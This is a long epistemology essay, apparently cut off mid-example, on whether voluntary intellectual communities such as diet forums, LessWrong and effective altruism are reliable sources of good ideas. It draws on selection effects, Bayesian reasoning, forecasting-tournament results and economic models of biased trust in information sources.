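# Are voluntary intellectual communities a reliable source of the best ideas?

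## The question, and three ways a group comes to share a belief

A voluntary intellectual community is a group that people join and leave by choice, held together by an interest in ideas. Examples include reading groups, online forums, philosophical circles, and movements with a theory about how to live or how to give money away. Members often come to agree on many things, including questions that divide people outside the group, and many conclude that their community has unusually good ideas. Whether they have good reason to think so is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

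Suppose a nurse joins an online forum about diet and ageing, and after a year she accepts most of what the regulars believe. When she lists the best ideas she knows about diet, she finds that she met all of them on the forum. That may be because careful people gather there, but her list would look much the same if she had stopped reading anything else, grown fond of the regulars, or picked a forum that suited what she already half believed.

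### What "reliable" could mean

Calling a group a "reliable source of the best ideas" can mean at least three things: that its members' average belief is accurate, that it has some of the best ideas on its subject along with others, or that a newcomer would do better listening to it than to whatever else is available.

A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that a certain diet makes people lose 2 kg in a year. Ninety of the forum's hundred members think the figure is 8 kg, and ten, who have read the trials closely, think it is 2 kg. The average belief is 7.4 kg, yet the forum contains the right answer and perhaps the best discussion of the trials anywhere. Adopting the average would cut the nurse's error from 10 kg to 5.4 kg if she would otherwise have believed a magazine that claims 12 kg, but would raise it from 1 kg to 5.4 kg if she would otherwise have believed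 a health agency's review that puts the loss at 3 kg. If all hundred members had instead copied the agency's figure, the forum's average would be accurate, but the forum would offer a newcomer nothing that she couldn't get from the agency.

People who argue about a community's merits are often judging different things. A defender who cites a brilliant essay is showing that the group contains good ideas, while a critic who cites a strange consensus is criticizing the average quality of its ideas, and both may be right. It is also fairly easy for a group to contain good ideas, since any large library does. Those ideas help the nurse only if she can tell which ten members to follow.

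### Selection, influence and evidence

Accuracy depends on how the members came to agree, and there are three ways for a belief to become common in a group.

Selection is the part of the agreement that comes from who joins, who stays and who leaves. Much of it works through homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others who already resemble them. For example, the nurse's friends who share her suspicion of sugar are more likely to hear about the forum from her and to enjoy it. Influence is the part that comes from members changing one another's minds, through arguments but also through repetition, prestige and friendship. A close-knit group may want agreement badly enough to stop weighing alternatives, which the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. The remaining part comes from evidence the group has gathered, when members read trials, run tests or check old predictions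 and change their views because of the results.

These can combine. Suppose 40% of the public believes that fasting slows ageing, and the forum attracts a hundred people, of whom 60 believe it. Over the year, 20 of the doubters lose patience and leave, and 12 of the remaining 20 change their minds. The forum now has 80 members, of whom 72, or 90%, are believers. Of the 50-point gap with the public, 20 points come from who joined, 15 from who left and 15 from people changing their minds. A visitor sees only the 90%, and even someone who knew the whole history would still have to find out whether trial data or the regulars' company persuaded those 12.

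That question has no perfectly clean answer, because the evidence one member finds reaches the others mostly through talk. What matters is whether the talk would have gone the same way had the claim been false. Probability theory makes this exact. A person's credence in a claim is the probability that they give to it. Their prior is their credence before they take some piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is their credence afterwards. If the evidence is the fact that the group agrees, Bayes' rule gives

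posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false).

Suppose a newcomer starts with a credence of 0.20 (odds of 1 to 4) in the claim about fasting, then learns that nearly everyone on the forum accepts it. The chances below are invented for illustration.

| What produced the agreement | Chance of agreement if true | Chance of agreement if false | Posterior |
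|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment of people who already believed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Mostly recruitment, with some testing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Mostly testing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

The newcomer sees the same agreement in every row but should draw a different conclusion in each. Selection can be more informative than it is in the top row. If the people the forum attracts were already good judges of such claims, more of them would arrive believing a true claim than a false one, and their agreement would carry some weight. Influence can also make agreement more informative when the members who persuade the others are the ones who have read the trials.

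Real communities mix all three, and outsiders find it hard to tell how much each contributes. The philosopher Helen De Cruz surveyed people on how persuasive they find the classic arguments for God's existence, and the answers showed that most philosophers of religion are theists. The blogger who summed up the debate in *Quick Links* (2012) said the main objection to deferring to them, as people defer to specialists in other fields, was self-selection, together with motivated reasoning and confirmation bias in how they weigh the arguments. On that account, believers enter the field because they believe, and their agreement says little about the arguments. But a headcount taken on one date is equally consistent with the arguments being good and winning people over. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know what these philosophers believed before they entered the field.

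Sometimes both processes happen at once. Philosophy majors score well on measures of critical reasoning, but this may be because good reasoners choose philosophy. According to Daily Nous' *The Benefits of Studying Philosophy*, Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez found that selection is part of the explanation, along with "initial and suggestive evidence" that the major itself makes students better thinkers. Their study concerns skill rather than belief, but the problem of telling the two processes apart is the same.

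In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller offers a test for cases where nobody can check the disputed claim directly. Miller argues that agreement among researchers is good evidence when shared knowledge is the best explanation of it, which means ruling out the rival explanations. The researchers may have reached the truth by luck. They may share a bias or have misleading evidence, so that they keep getting things wrong however hard they try. Or they may have agreed for reasons unconnected with truth. For this last kind, Miller uses the historian John Beatty's example of a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it hid their substantial disagreement about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves.

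According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation of a group's shared belief when three conditions hold together: the parties use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, varied lines of evidence point the same way, and the people who agree are socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree. Voluntary communities probably do best on common standards, since a shared vocabulary and idea of what counts as a good argument are much of what draws people in. They look weakest on diversity for the same reason.

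### What a member can conclude from the inside

Unlike an outsider, the nurse already believes what the forum believes and has reasons that seem good to her. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described the same predicament in the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford valued the distinction between analytic truths, which are true merely because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which are true for some more substantial reason. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, had argued that there are no analytic truths. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely and decided that they failed. Later he noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, and he could not believe this was a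 coincidence. Students at each university had learned one side's arguments first-hand, which gave those arguments extra force. So in some sense Cohen accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

Cohen grants that Oxford may have given him a deeper case for the distinction than Harvard students heard, but he says he can be pretty sure that Harvard had an equally deep case against it. His general principle is that people lack good reason to believe something over its rival if they cannot justifiably think their grounds are better than the other side's. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round still has good reason to believe it, because that person's grounds really are overwhelming. But the principle puts many other beliefs in doubt, and Cohen was not certain that the argument built on it was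 sound. Boot, in a reply also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, calls the argument fallacious.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) seems to give the most usable answer. Everyone's beliefs are shaped by things that have no bearing on their truth, such as a birthplace or a choice of school, so such an influence is not enough by itself to discredit a belief. People should become less confident when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Vavova imagines an experiment in which people read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. They then learn that a hidden cue primed half of them to read the data that way. A participant cannot use her belief that pet therapy works to conclude that she was in the unprimed half. She has learned that there is a 50% chance that the cue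 distorted her judgment, so she should become less confident.

On Vavova's reading, Cohen has a similar problem. Leaving the disputed distinction aside, he thought Harvard and Oxford were equally good at training philosophers. Yet their students came out with opposite views, so at least one group is wrong, and he has no independent reason to think it is Harvard's. He would have had one if Quine had been a spellbinding teacher and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a dull one. Cohen could then have suspected that Harvard's students were swayed by their teacher's charisma, and kept his belief.

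So the nurse cannot show that the forum is reliable by pointing out that it is right about fasting. She could point to its record on questions that others have since settled, if that record is good. Unlike Cohen, she chose her group partly for its ideas, but this helps her only to the extent that her judgment of ideas was good before she joined, and the forum's approval doesn't test that judgment.

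### Which communities

Political scientists use a similar-sounding term, "epistemic community", for something narrower. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on how states coordinate policy, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes what, criteria for judging knowledge, and a policy project. The issue's cases include experts on the ozone layer, whaling and nuclear arms control. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists.

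The nurse's forum lacks the credentials, and no government consults it. Haas also builds shared beliefs into the definition, to study how experts who already agree come to shape what states do, but with a voluntary intellectual community we still need to explain the agreement. The biologist Ludwik Fleck's "thought collective", which Haas describes as a group with a common style of thinking, is a closer match.

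Much of the explicit debate about whether such groups deserve trust comes from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its welcome page describes the site as devoted to improving human reasoning and decision-making, with a strong interest in making powerful AI safe. The page sends newcomers first to the Sequences, a long series of essays mostly by Yudkowsky, to understand the site's outlook. That advice must produce both influence and selection, since the essays will persuade some readers and others will leave. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them, in fields from global health to animal welfare to catastrophic risk. *The Median Researcher Problem*, a LessWrong post, argues that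 a small community of unusually able and well-informed people can outperform a whole research field fairly easily, and gives LessWrong as an example. A commenter in the EA discussion *Does EA get the best people?* thinks that these communities attract unusual minds, with predictable drawbacks as well as strengths, but probably not the very best people in ability, ethics or rigour. Both claims are about selection, meaning who joins a community before its members influence them.

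## The argument that people who choose to join bring good ideas

The case for trusting a community that people choose to join runs as follows:

1. Able and curious people look for good thinking more than others do.
2. They can recognise it, at least some of the time, when they come across it.
3. They gather where they find it.
4. So the gathering place holds better ideas than a random group of people would.

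The argument is probably right that many communities have better ideas than a random group would. But people can usually consult better sources than a random group. The nurse on the diet forum, for example, could also read a health agency's review or ask a dietitian. The argument depends most on its second premise, because people who couldn't tell good thinking from bad would still gather somewhere, but not where the thinking was good. To get from able people to better ideas, it also needs the unstated assumption that ability makes people right more often about whatever the community discusses.

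### How far choosing beats chance

Sceptics often object by asking how likely it is that one's own community has the best ideas, when members of so many others think the same of theirs.

The question is most pressing when chance really did decide which community someone joined. In *Lucky to Be Rational*, the philosopher Elga imagines a version of Cohen's case in which a scholar picks his graduate school by tossing a coin. Elga thinks the scholar should lose confidence only if the choice of school put him at risk of failing to meet his own standards of reasoning.

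Most people who join a forum or a movement have not tossed a coin, and defenders reply that this changes the odds. It does, though less than one might hope. Suppose there are ten communities, one of which is the best. Random assignment gives each person a 10% chance of landing in it. If joiners are three times as likely to pick the best community as any one of the others, the chance rises to 3/12, or 25%. In general, with n communities and joiners who favour the best one by a factor of k,

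chance of being in the best community = k ÷ (k + n − 1).

Suppose joiners are k times as likely to choose the best community as any other given one. With ten communities and a k of 3, choosing helps, but three joiners in four still end up outside the best community. For most joiners to end up in it, k would have to be above 9. With a hundred communities and a k of 3, a joiner has only about a 3% chance of choosing the best one.

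The benefit of choosing a community depends on how much better the best one is than the others. If its members are right about 80% of disputed questions and members of the other communities are right about 60%, the average joiner would be right 62% of the time under random assignment and 65% of the time when allowed to choose.

A member might not worry about this. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good evidence for a belief could count the upbringing that led them to it as good luck. Vavova replies that people must also count evidence that they have made a mistake, as the readers of the pet therapy data had to. Learning that three in four joiners chose wrongly is weaker evidence of the same kind.

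A community seems less likely to be right when its members agree on many unrelated questions. In US politics, a person's view on gun control helps to predict their view on the minimum wage, although neither view is a reason to hold the other. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, argues that partisans should therefore become less confident. If one party is right about all the disputed questions, the other is wrong about all of them, which is far worse than guessing, and it is hard to see what could mislead people on so many separate subjects. Greater intelligence on one side wouldn't explain this, because the less intelligent side's mistakes should then be scattered. In Joshi's example of a hard physics quiz, physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while everyone else's would vary widely.

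Voluntary communities seem closer to the quiz than to the party system. Rationalists face a public with scattered opinions, rather than a single rival group that holds the opposite of everything they believe, so they could be right about many unrelated things without anyone else being consistently wrong. But a group whose members all copy one leader also gives uniform answers, so from outside it looks just like the physicists.

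In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden reaches the opposite conclusion to Joshi about the political case, and argues that people in a cluster should become more confident that they are right about everything. In Hedden's model, some people think for themselves and are right on each question more often than not. Others copy all their answers from a randomly chosen leader. Among the independent thinkers, the fully correct set of answers is more common than any other single set, so a cluster forms around it.

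Suppose, using invented numbers, that independent thinkers answer seven yes-or-no questions and get each one right 60% of the time. About 2.8% of them (0.6 to the seventh power) get all seven right, while any particular set of answers with one mistake turns up 1.9% of the time. Suppose also that there are 10,000 people, and half of them copy one of five leaders, who have 1,000 followers each. On average, about 280 people will be right about everything, and all of them will be in clusters, which together have about 5,400 members. Being in a cluster therefore raises a person's chance of being right about everything from about 3% to about 5%. Hedden is correct about the direction of the effect, but the gain is small because each leader's 1,000 followers far outnumber the 140 or so people who get everything right by themselves.

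### Many able people, most of them elsewhere

Even if a joiner has chosen well and the community is full of able people, it can still contain only a small fraction of all able people.

By a generous count, there are about 20,000 rationalists and effective altruists. If a community of that size were drawn from a population of 300 million and its average member were 1.5 standard deviations above the public's average in general ability, that member would outscore about 93% of the public. If ability followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 1,300 members would be more than 3 standard deviations above the public's average, a level that about one person in 740 in the population reaches. Such people would be 50 times as common in the community as in the population, but the population would have about 405,000 of them, and the community would have about 0.3% of that total.

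Non-members outnumber members by a similar margin in the profession these communities draw on most. In one survey of LessWrong users, a little over half worked with computers. If that share holds for 10,000 American members, they include about 5,650 of the country's 4.4 million software engineers, or 0.13%.

Newcomers notice the density. Someone who talks to twenty members will probably meet one or two of these exceptional people, and may naturally infer that the community is where such people are. But the share is the relevant figure for judging where the best ideas come from. If the best idea on some subject is equally likely to occur to any of the 405,000, the odds are about 300 to 1 that it occurred to someone outside the community.

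The communities' share is far higher in subjects they founded or have almost to themselves, such as the suffering of wild animals. They may well hold the best ideas available there, but with so few competitors, that is weak evidence that the ideas are good. The public is also too easy a comparison when judging the communities' proportion of able people. A university department or professional society may have just as high a proportion, and its members will usually know more about their own subject.

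### Finding good ideas that others produced

A community can be a good source of ideas by picking out the best ones, even if it doesn't produce them. This is the strongest part of the LessWrong post on median researchers, which names LessWrong as a community able to outdo whole fields. According to the post, typical researchers do most of the reading, citing and repeating in a field, so the ideas that spread are the ones they find convincing. If they don't understand statistics, work with bad statistics will spread even though the best people in the field can see what is wrong with it. A small group with a stronger typical member would filter the same work better.

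A toy model makes the claim precise. Suppose that every reader who misses the flaw in a paper recommends it to two other people, and that readers who spot the flaw recommend it to nobody. If 20% of readers can spot the flaw, each reader leads to an average of 1.6 new ones, and a single initial reader leads to about 110 new readers in the tenth round. If 60% can spot it, each reader leads to an average of only 0.8 new ones, and people eventually stop recommending the paper. The break-even point is 50%, so in this model, whether the paper spreads depends on whether the median reader can spot the flaw.

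But the more people each fooled reader tells, the larger the share of readers who must be able to spot the flaw to stop it spreading. If each tells five people, that share is 80%. A close-knit forum where everybody reads the same posts therefore needs sharper members than a scattered field does to filter equally well. The members also need to know the relevant subject. Programmers who are good at statistics may catch a misused significance test in a nutrition trial but miss that the trial measured the wrong hormone.

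The post cites the replication crisis as evidence, when many published findings, notably in psychology, did not hold up after other researchers repeated the studies. People had warned about bad statistics well before then, but practice hardly changed. That fits the post's theory, but career incentives are a simpler explanation. A LessWrong reader recalled a researcher who admitted before the crisis that the field stood on shaky foundations and said that this was how the game was played. If ordinary researchers could see the problem but had careers to protect, a community might do better mainly because its members' jobs don't depend on publishing, rather than because of their ability.

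Another reader objected that much of academia also has able people and norms about statistics, and is harder to enter than a forum. This seems to me a valid challenge to the general claim.

 The post's case is better for particular skills that a field lacks and a community happens to have.

### Whether good judgment carries over

LessWrong's members discuss physics, diet, economics and the future of technology, so the selection argument works only if people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* makes a bold version of this claim. Yudkowsky supposes that people who hold one unorthodox view are more likely to hold others, and that a smaller cluster of them depart from the mainstream because they have thought carefully and are right. To find this cluster, he would start with a few disputed questions whose answers he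 considers certain. He is sure that there is no God and that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, meaning that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He also rejects "zombies", imagined beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. One could then poll ten thousand intellectuals and see what else those who agree with him on these questions believe. If they were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, Yudkowsky would take a closer look at it.

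Yudkowsky had never heard of anyone running such a poll. Suppose someone did, and his three anchor answers are all correct. Suppose also that half of the people polled are good judges, who are right about 70% of hard questions in any field, and the rest are right about 50%. A person picked at random is right 60% of the time. Someone who got one anchor question right will be right about the next question 62% of the time, and someone who got all three right, 65%. It would take about ten anchor questions to get close to 70%, even assuming that good judgment carries over completely to other fields and that people's answers to the anchor questions are independent. Yudkowsky concedes that his three have more in common with each other than with a question about diet.

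The method also has a problem when a community applies it to itself. A reader pointed out that once people know which answers mark a good thinker, some will give those answers to look like one. The reply was that nobody would use these questions to poll LessWrong readers. That is sensible, but it means that agreement on them cannot show that LessWrong's members judge well.

Scott Alexander, on the blog Slate Star Codex (2015), asked whether there is a "general factor of correctness", similar to the general factor behind performance on different intelligence tests. He gave several reasons why apparent evidence for one could mislead. People who always agree with the experts will score well without showing any judgment of their own, so only departures from expert opinion should count. The factor might just be intelligence or education. It might also distinguish only poor judgment from average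 judgment. People who believe in Bigfoot may be wrong about much else, but knowing that wouldn't help anyone identify the unusually wise.

Alexander's own data were limited. He used a survey of LessWrong readers to make a rough measure of calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people give their predictions match how often those predictions come true. The measure correlated at 0.14 with IQ and 0.13 with belief in global warming. These correlations are probably weaker than they would be in the general public, because LessWrong readers vary less in ability.

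The selection argument depends heavily on the size of this correlation. If a community selects only for ability, its average advantage in accuracy is its average advantage in ability multiplied by the correlation between the two. If its average member is 1.5 standard deviations above the public average in ability, that member outscores 93% of the public on ability. With a correlation of 0.3, the same member is 0.45 standard deviations above the public average in accuracy and is more accurate than 67% of the public. With a correlation of 0.14, the member is more accurate than 58% of the public.

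Ability may not help at all on politically charged questions. Joshi cites experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which liberals and conservatives were about equally prone to misread data in favour of their existing views. People who were good with numbers used that skill selectively, and they tended to be more polarized. A community of clever people who already lean one way could therefore be worse at reading the evidence on that subject than a less clever but more mixed group.

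Unorthodox views also attract readers for reasons that have nothing to do with ability. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a blog post by someone who used to take many such views seriously, argues that they spread because people enjoy seeing a clever writer attack something respectable. For example, it describes people who came to think that education has no benefits after reading the economist Bryan Caplan's book against it, while a literature review that found significant benefits went unread. If people join a community because its writing is provocative, the second premise of the selection argument is doubtful, because those people are recognising something other than good thinking.

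One commenter noticed a bias in the other direction. When unorthodox thinkers are right and persuasive, their view stops being unorthodox. Suppose a community once backed 20 unpopular claims, 8 of them true, and everyone has since accepted 6 of the 8. Of the 14 claims that still look eccentric, 2 are true. An outsider who judged the community by those claims would put its success rate at 14%, when it was really 40%. A fair test needs a list of claims recorded in advance.

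### What happened when someone kept score

Forecasting tournaments provide such lists. Participants put probabilities on future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes them as contests on equal terms that show which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate, and on which topics. The best known began in 2011, when IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, invited five university-based groups to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, produced the best forecasts two years in a row.

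The project began like a voluntary intellectual community, recruiting through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that entrants needed a university degree and had to take about two hours of tests, and that almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that the 743 forecasters it studied were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Alexander was wrong to describe the project's forecasters in 2015 as a few thousand average people.

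Unlike most communities, the project then randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, which made it possible to separate the effects of training and teamwork from the effects of who had joined. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Some worked alone, and others worked in online teams whose members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. The project also named the first year's 60 best performers, about the top 2%, "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of twelve for the second year.

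The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and anyone who answers 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.50 whatever happens. As AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* works out, a person who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time averages 0.32. These were the average scores in the second year, by how long a question had been open:

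| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The top row comes closest to showing what self-selection produces without help. These volunteers were educated and liked the subject enough to spend months on it, but in the first week of a question they did only slightly better than someone would by always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions.

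In the middle weeks, training alone lowered the error from 0.39 to 0.36, teamwork alone to 0.32, and the two together to 0.28. The superforecasters' error was 0.19, about a third lower than that. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues also compared scores within each question, and the superforecasters still scored much better.

That last third is the best available measure of what selecting people by results can do, but selection may not account for all of it. The project put all of its top performers together and left none in ordinary teams, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from selecting them and how much from grouping them. The top performers also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in the regular teams, which gave them more chances to take in fresh news.

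Luck explains little of the superforecasters' success. If a thousand people answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 31 would get all five right, and a list of top performers always includes some people like that. Their scores should fall back towards the average in the next round. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports no such fall among the superforecasters for two years in a row. AI Impacts describes some falling back, with roughly 70% keeping their status from one year to the next. Pure luck would have let only about 2% keep it. The two accounts are compatible, since the elite teams may have improved their members enough to hide a decline in the average.

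"Superforecaster" is still only a name for people above a cut-off. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's book about the project, and *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* both point out that somebody has to be in the top 2% of any group, and that nothing indicates a gap between them and the people just below. Mellers and colleagues found that better forecasters scored higher on intelligence and open-mindedness. According to the review, mathematical skill predicted accuracy about as well as the other traits did, and Tetlock puts most weight on a real understanding of logic and probability. Superforecasters were less likely to call things certain, or to say 50% whenever they were unsure, and more willing to admit mistakes. Ability does help, then, but the project had scores and did not have to guess who had these qualities.

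Most communities choose members and leaders in other ways. Anyone can join LessWrong, and standing there depends partly on karma, the points that readers award to posts they like. One user remarked that a person could earn a lot of karma without knowing any statistics or economics. Votes may partly reflect good judgment, but readers can also vote for posts because they agree with them, and they can vote before they know whether a post's claims turn out to be right.

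Communities that cite results tend to cite a few famous ones, which are a poor substitute for an overall score. One question in the tournament was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Someone who compared the two methods on this question alone would have wrongly preferred untrained people working alone.

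The diet forum could also score its members' predictions. Suppose its ten careful readers can predict the results of new trials 80% of the time and the other ninety members 60% of the time. After ten trials, about seven of the careful readers will have at least eight correct predictions, but so will about fifteen of the others, by luck. After fifty trials, about nine of the careful readers will have at least 37 correct predictions, compared with only two or three of the others. The nurse would then know whom to follow, if the forum had recorded its predictions and she was willing to wait for fifty trials.

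## Why each group can think itself the best informed

Few forums keep such records, so the nurse is likely to follow whoever seems to talk sense, which she has to judge by what she already believes. If she thinks sugar is the main cause of weight gain, a regular who blames sugar will seem well informed, and one who blames lack of exercise will seem to have missed the point. This leaves a gap in the argument that people recognise good thinking when they come across it, because often they can only tell whether someone agrees with them, and they take that as a sign that the person is right.

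The nurse's reasoning is circular. She trusts the regulars because she thinks they are right about sugar, and she becomes surer about sugar because people she trusts agree with her. Two economic models show how much this kind of reasoning can strengthen beliefs, even among people who want only good information.

### Suen's two clubs

In *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (2008), the economist Wing Suen used a model to try to explain why people prefer to exchange information with those who already think as they do. Nobody in the model enjoys agreement for its own sake.

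The model has a question with two possible answers, such as whether fasting slows ageing. A fraction π of the population is informed. Each informed person receives a private piece of evidence that points to the true answer with probability q, which is greater than a half. Everyone else receives noise, which is equally likely to point to either answer, whichever is true. Nobody can tell noise from evidence, and everyone assumes they received evidence. They update by Bayes' rule, so someone who started at 50% ends up with a credence of q in the answer their evidence or noise favoured. Everyone then joins one of two groups, and each person wants the group with the higher ratio of informed to uninformed members.

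People can't see who is informed, but they can try to infer it from what others believe, because real evidence tends to pull beliefs towards the truth and noise doesn't. Someone who thinks fasting works therefore expects most informed people to agree.

Suen shows that if at least some people strictly prefer one group to the other, a single cut-off divides the population (Lemma 1). Everyone whose credence in a given answer is above the cut-off is in one group, and everyone else is in the other. Suen also shows that there is always a cut-off at which nobody wants to switch groups (Proposition 1).

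Suen's groups are stable because people have no common standard for who is informed. Each side thinks the other is the inferior club and is happy to stay where it is. If everyone used the same standard, a club that people join for its quality could lose its best members as worse ones arrived.

Suppose that fasting really does slow ageing, and that 1,000 people each start out 50% confident that it does. Of these people, 30% are informed (π = 0.3), and real evidence is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8).

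| | Believers' group | Sceptics' group |
|---|---|---|
| Informed members | 240 | 60 |
| Members relying on noise | 350 | 350 |
| Share informed | 41% | 15% |

The members don't know these figures. A believer is 80% sure that fasting works, so she thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is the group with 41% informed and a 20% chance that it is the one with 15%:

expected share informed in her own group = 0.8 × 40.7% + 0.2 × 14.6% = 35.5%

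expected share informed in the other group = 0.8 × 14.6% + 0.2 × 40.7% = 19.8%

A sceptic who is 80% sure that fasting does not work does the same calculation with the groups reversed and gets the same two figures. Everyone expects their own group to have nearly twice the other's share of informed people, and 410 of the 1,000 are wrong. A member's belief that her group is better informed is therefore no evidence that it is, because people in the less informed group are just as likely to believe the same of theirs. Members of both groups also come to think poorly of the other side without anyone teaching them to distrust it.

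Talking to other members doesn't correct the mistake. In this example, each group consists of exactly those people whose evidence or noise pointed the same way, so ten conversations inside the group will produce ten confirmations whether or not fasting works. A member who treated those ten people as a random sample of the public would go from 80% to more than 99% sure. She would do better to compare the sizes of the two groups. Believers outnumber sceptics by 590 to 410, and because everyone started at 50%, only real evidence could have produced that majority. In real life, a view can also have more supporters because it was popular to begin with.

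Members are overconfident, since all of them assume that their own evidence is real when 70% are relying on noise, but Suen points out that the result does not depend on this. If each member allowed for a 70% chance of having received noise, they would be only 59% sure of their view, and would expect 30% of their own group to be informed, against 25% of the other. The gap shrinks from about 16 percentage points to 5, so overconfidence accounts for most of it in this example, but not all. Because 30% is also the share of informed people in the whole population, these more modest members would still think the rival group worse informed than their own, but would not expect their own to be better informed than a random sample of the public.

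Suen also lets people stay out of both groups and learn from random members of the public. People with strong views still prefer like-minded company, and only those near the middle ever stay out. When a question has a range of answers, a third group of moderates can form, but only under certain conditions. If real evidence spreads people's beliefs more widely than noise does, everyone expects the middle to be full of uninformed people, and even moderates don't want to join a moderate group.

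### How a small bias grows

The people in Suen's model choose a group once, based on one question. Someone who reads a source for years has much more evidence about it, and we might expect them to learn how good it is. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) models this longer process.

The paper's examples come from political news, such as claims about masks or election fraud, but the reasoning applies to any source readers cannot check directly. In each period, a reader faces a new question. She works out a rough answer from logic and experience, sees what the source reports, and never learns the truth. Over many questions, she estimates the source's accuracy from how closely its reports match her own conclusions. She knows her own reasoning is unreliable, but she assumes it doesn't lean to one side.

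Accuracy here means the correlation between someone's answers and the truth, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Bias means the correlation between their answers and the position that one side favours, leaving aside any truth in that position. If the reader has accuracy a and bias b, and the source has accuracy α and bias β, then

correlation between reader and source = (a × α) + (b × β).

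The reader believes that b is zero, so she thinks that the whole correlation comes from accuracy. To estimate α, she divides by a:

trust in the source = α + (b × β) ÷ a.

The second term is her mistake. It is positive when she and the source lean the same way, and it grows as her own reasoning gets weaker.

Suppose the nurse's reasoning about diet has an accuracy of 0.2 and a slight bias of 0.1 towards natural remedies. The forum has a strong bias in the same direction, and the health agency is neutral and twice as accurate as the nurse.

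| | Forum | Health agency |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Bias | 0.70 | 0 |
| Correlation with the nurse's reasoning | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Her trust in the source | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Her trust if her own accuracy were 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The nurse trusts the forum more than the agency because her own reasoning is weak. Even a perfectly accurate, unbiased source would correlate with it at only 0.2, so the forum's correlation of 0.13 looks high. Shared bias contributes 0.07 of that 0.13, and dividing by 0.2 turns it into 0.35 of undeserved trust. If her own accuracy were 0.8, the same bias would add only 0.09, and she would prefer the agency by a wide margin. Another nurse with equally weak reasoning but an equally slight bias in the opposite direction would put the forum's accuracy at −0.05 and conclude that it was useless.

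More experience would not help either of them, because these are the estimates they would reach after unlimited questions. The problem is probably worst for newcomers, who often join a community to learn about a subject they don't yet understand, which is when they are least able to judge for themselves whom to trust.

Gentzkow and colleagues also consider readers who don't know how accurate their own reasoning is. These readers never underestimate their accuracy, and biased ones can become overconfident because they take their agreement with a slanted source as a sign that they reason well. For example, a reader with an accuracy of 0.05 and a bias of 0.1 could come to believe her accuracy is at least 0.11.

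In this model, following the usual advice to read more widely can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or increase it. Suppose there are three news outlets, one neutral and two slanted in opposite directions, and that slant is the only source of error. Two readers have the nurse's accuracy of 0.2 and opposite biases of 0.1.

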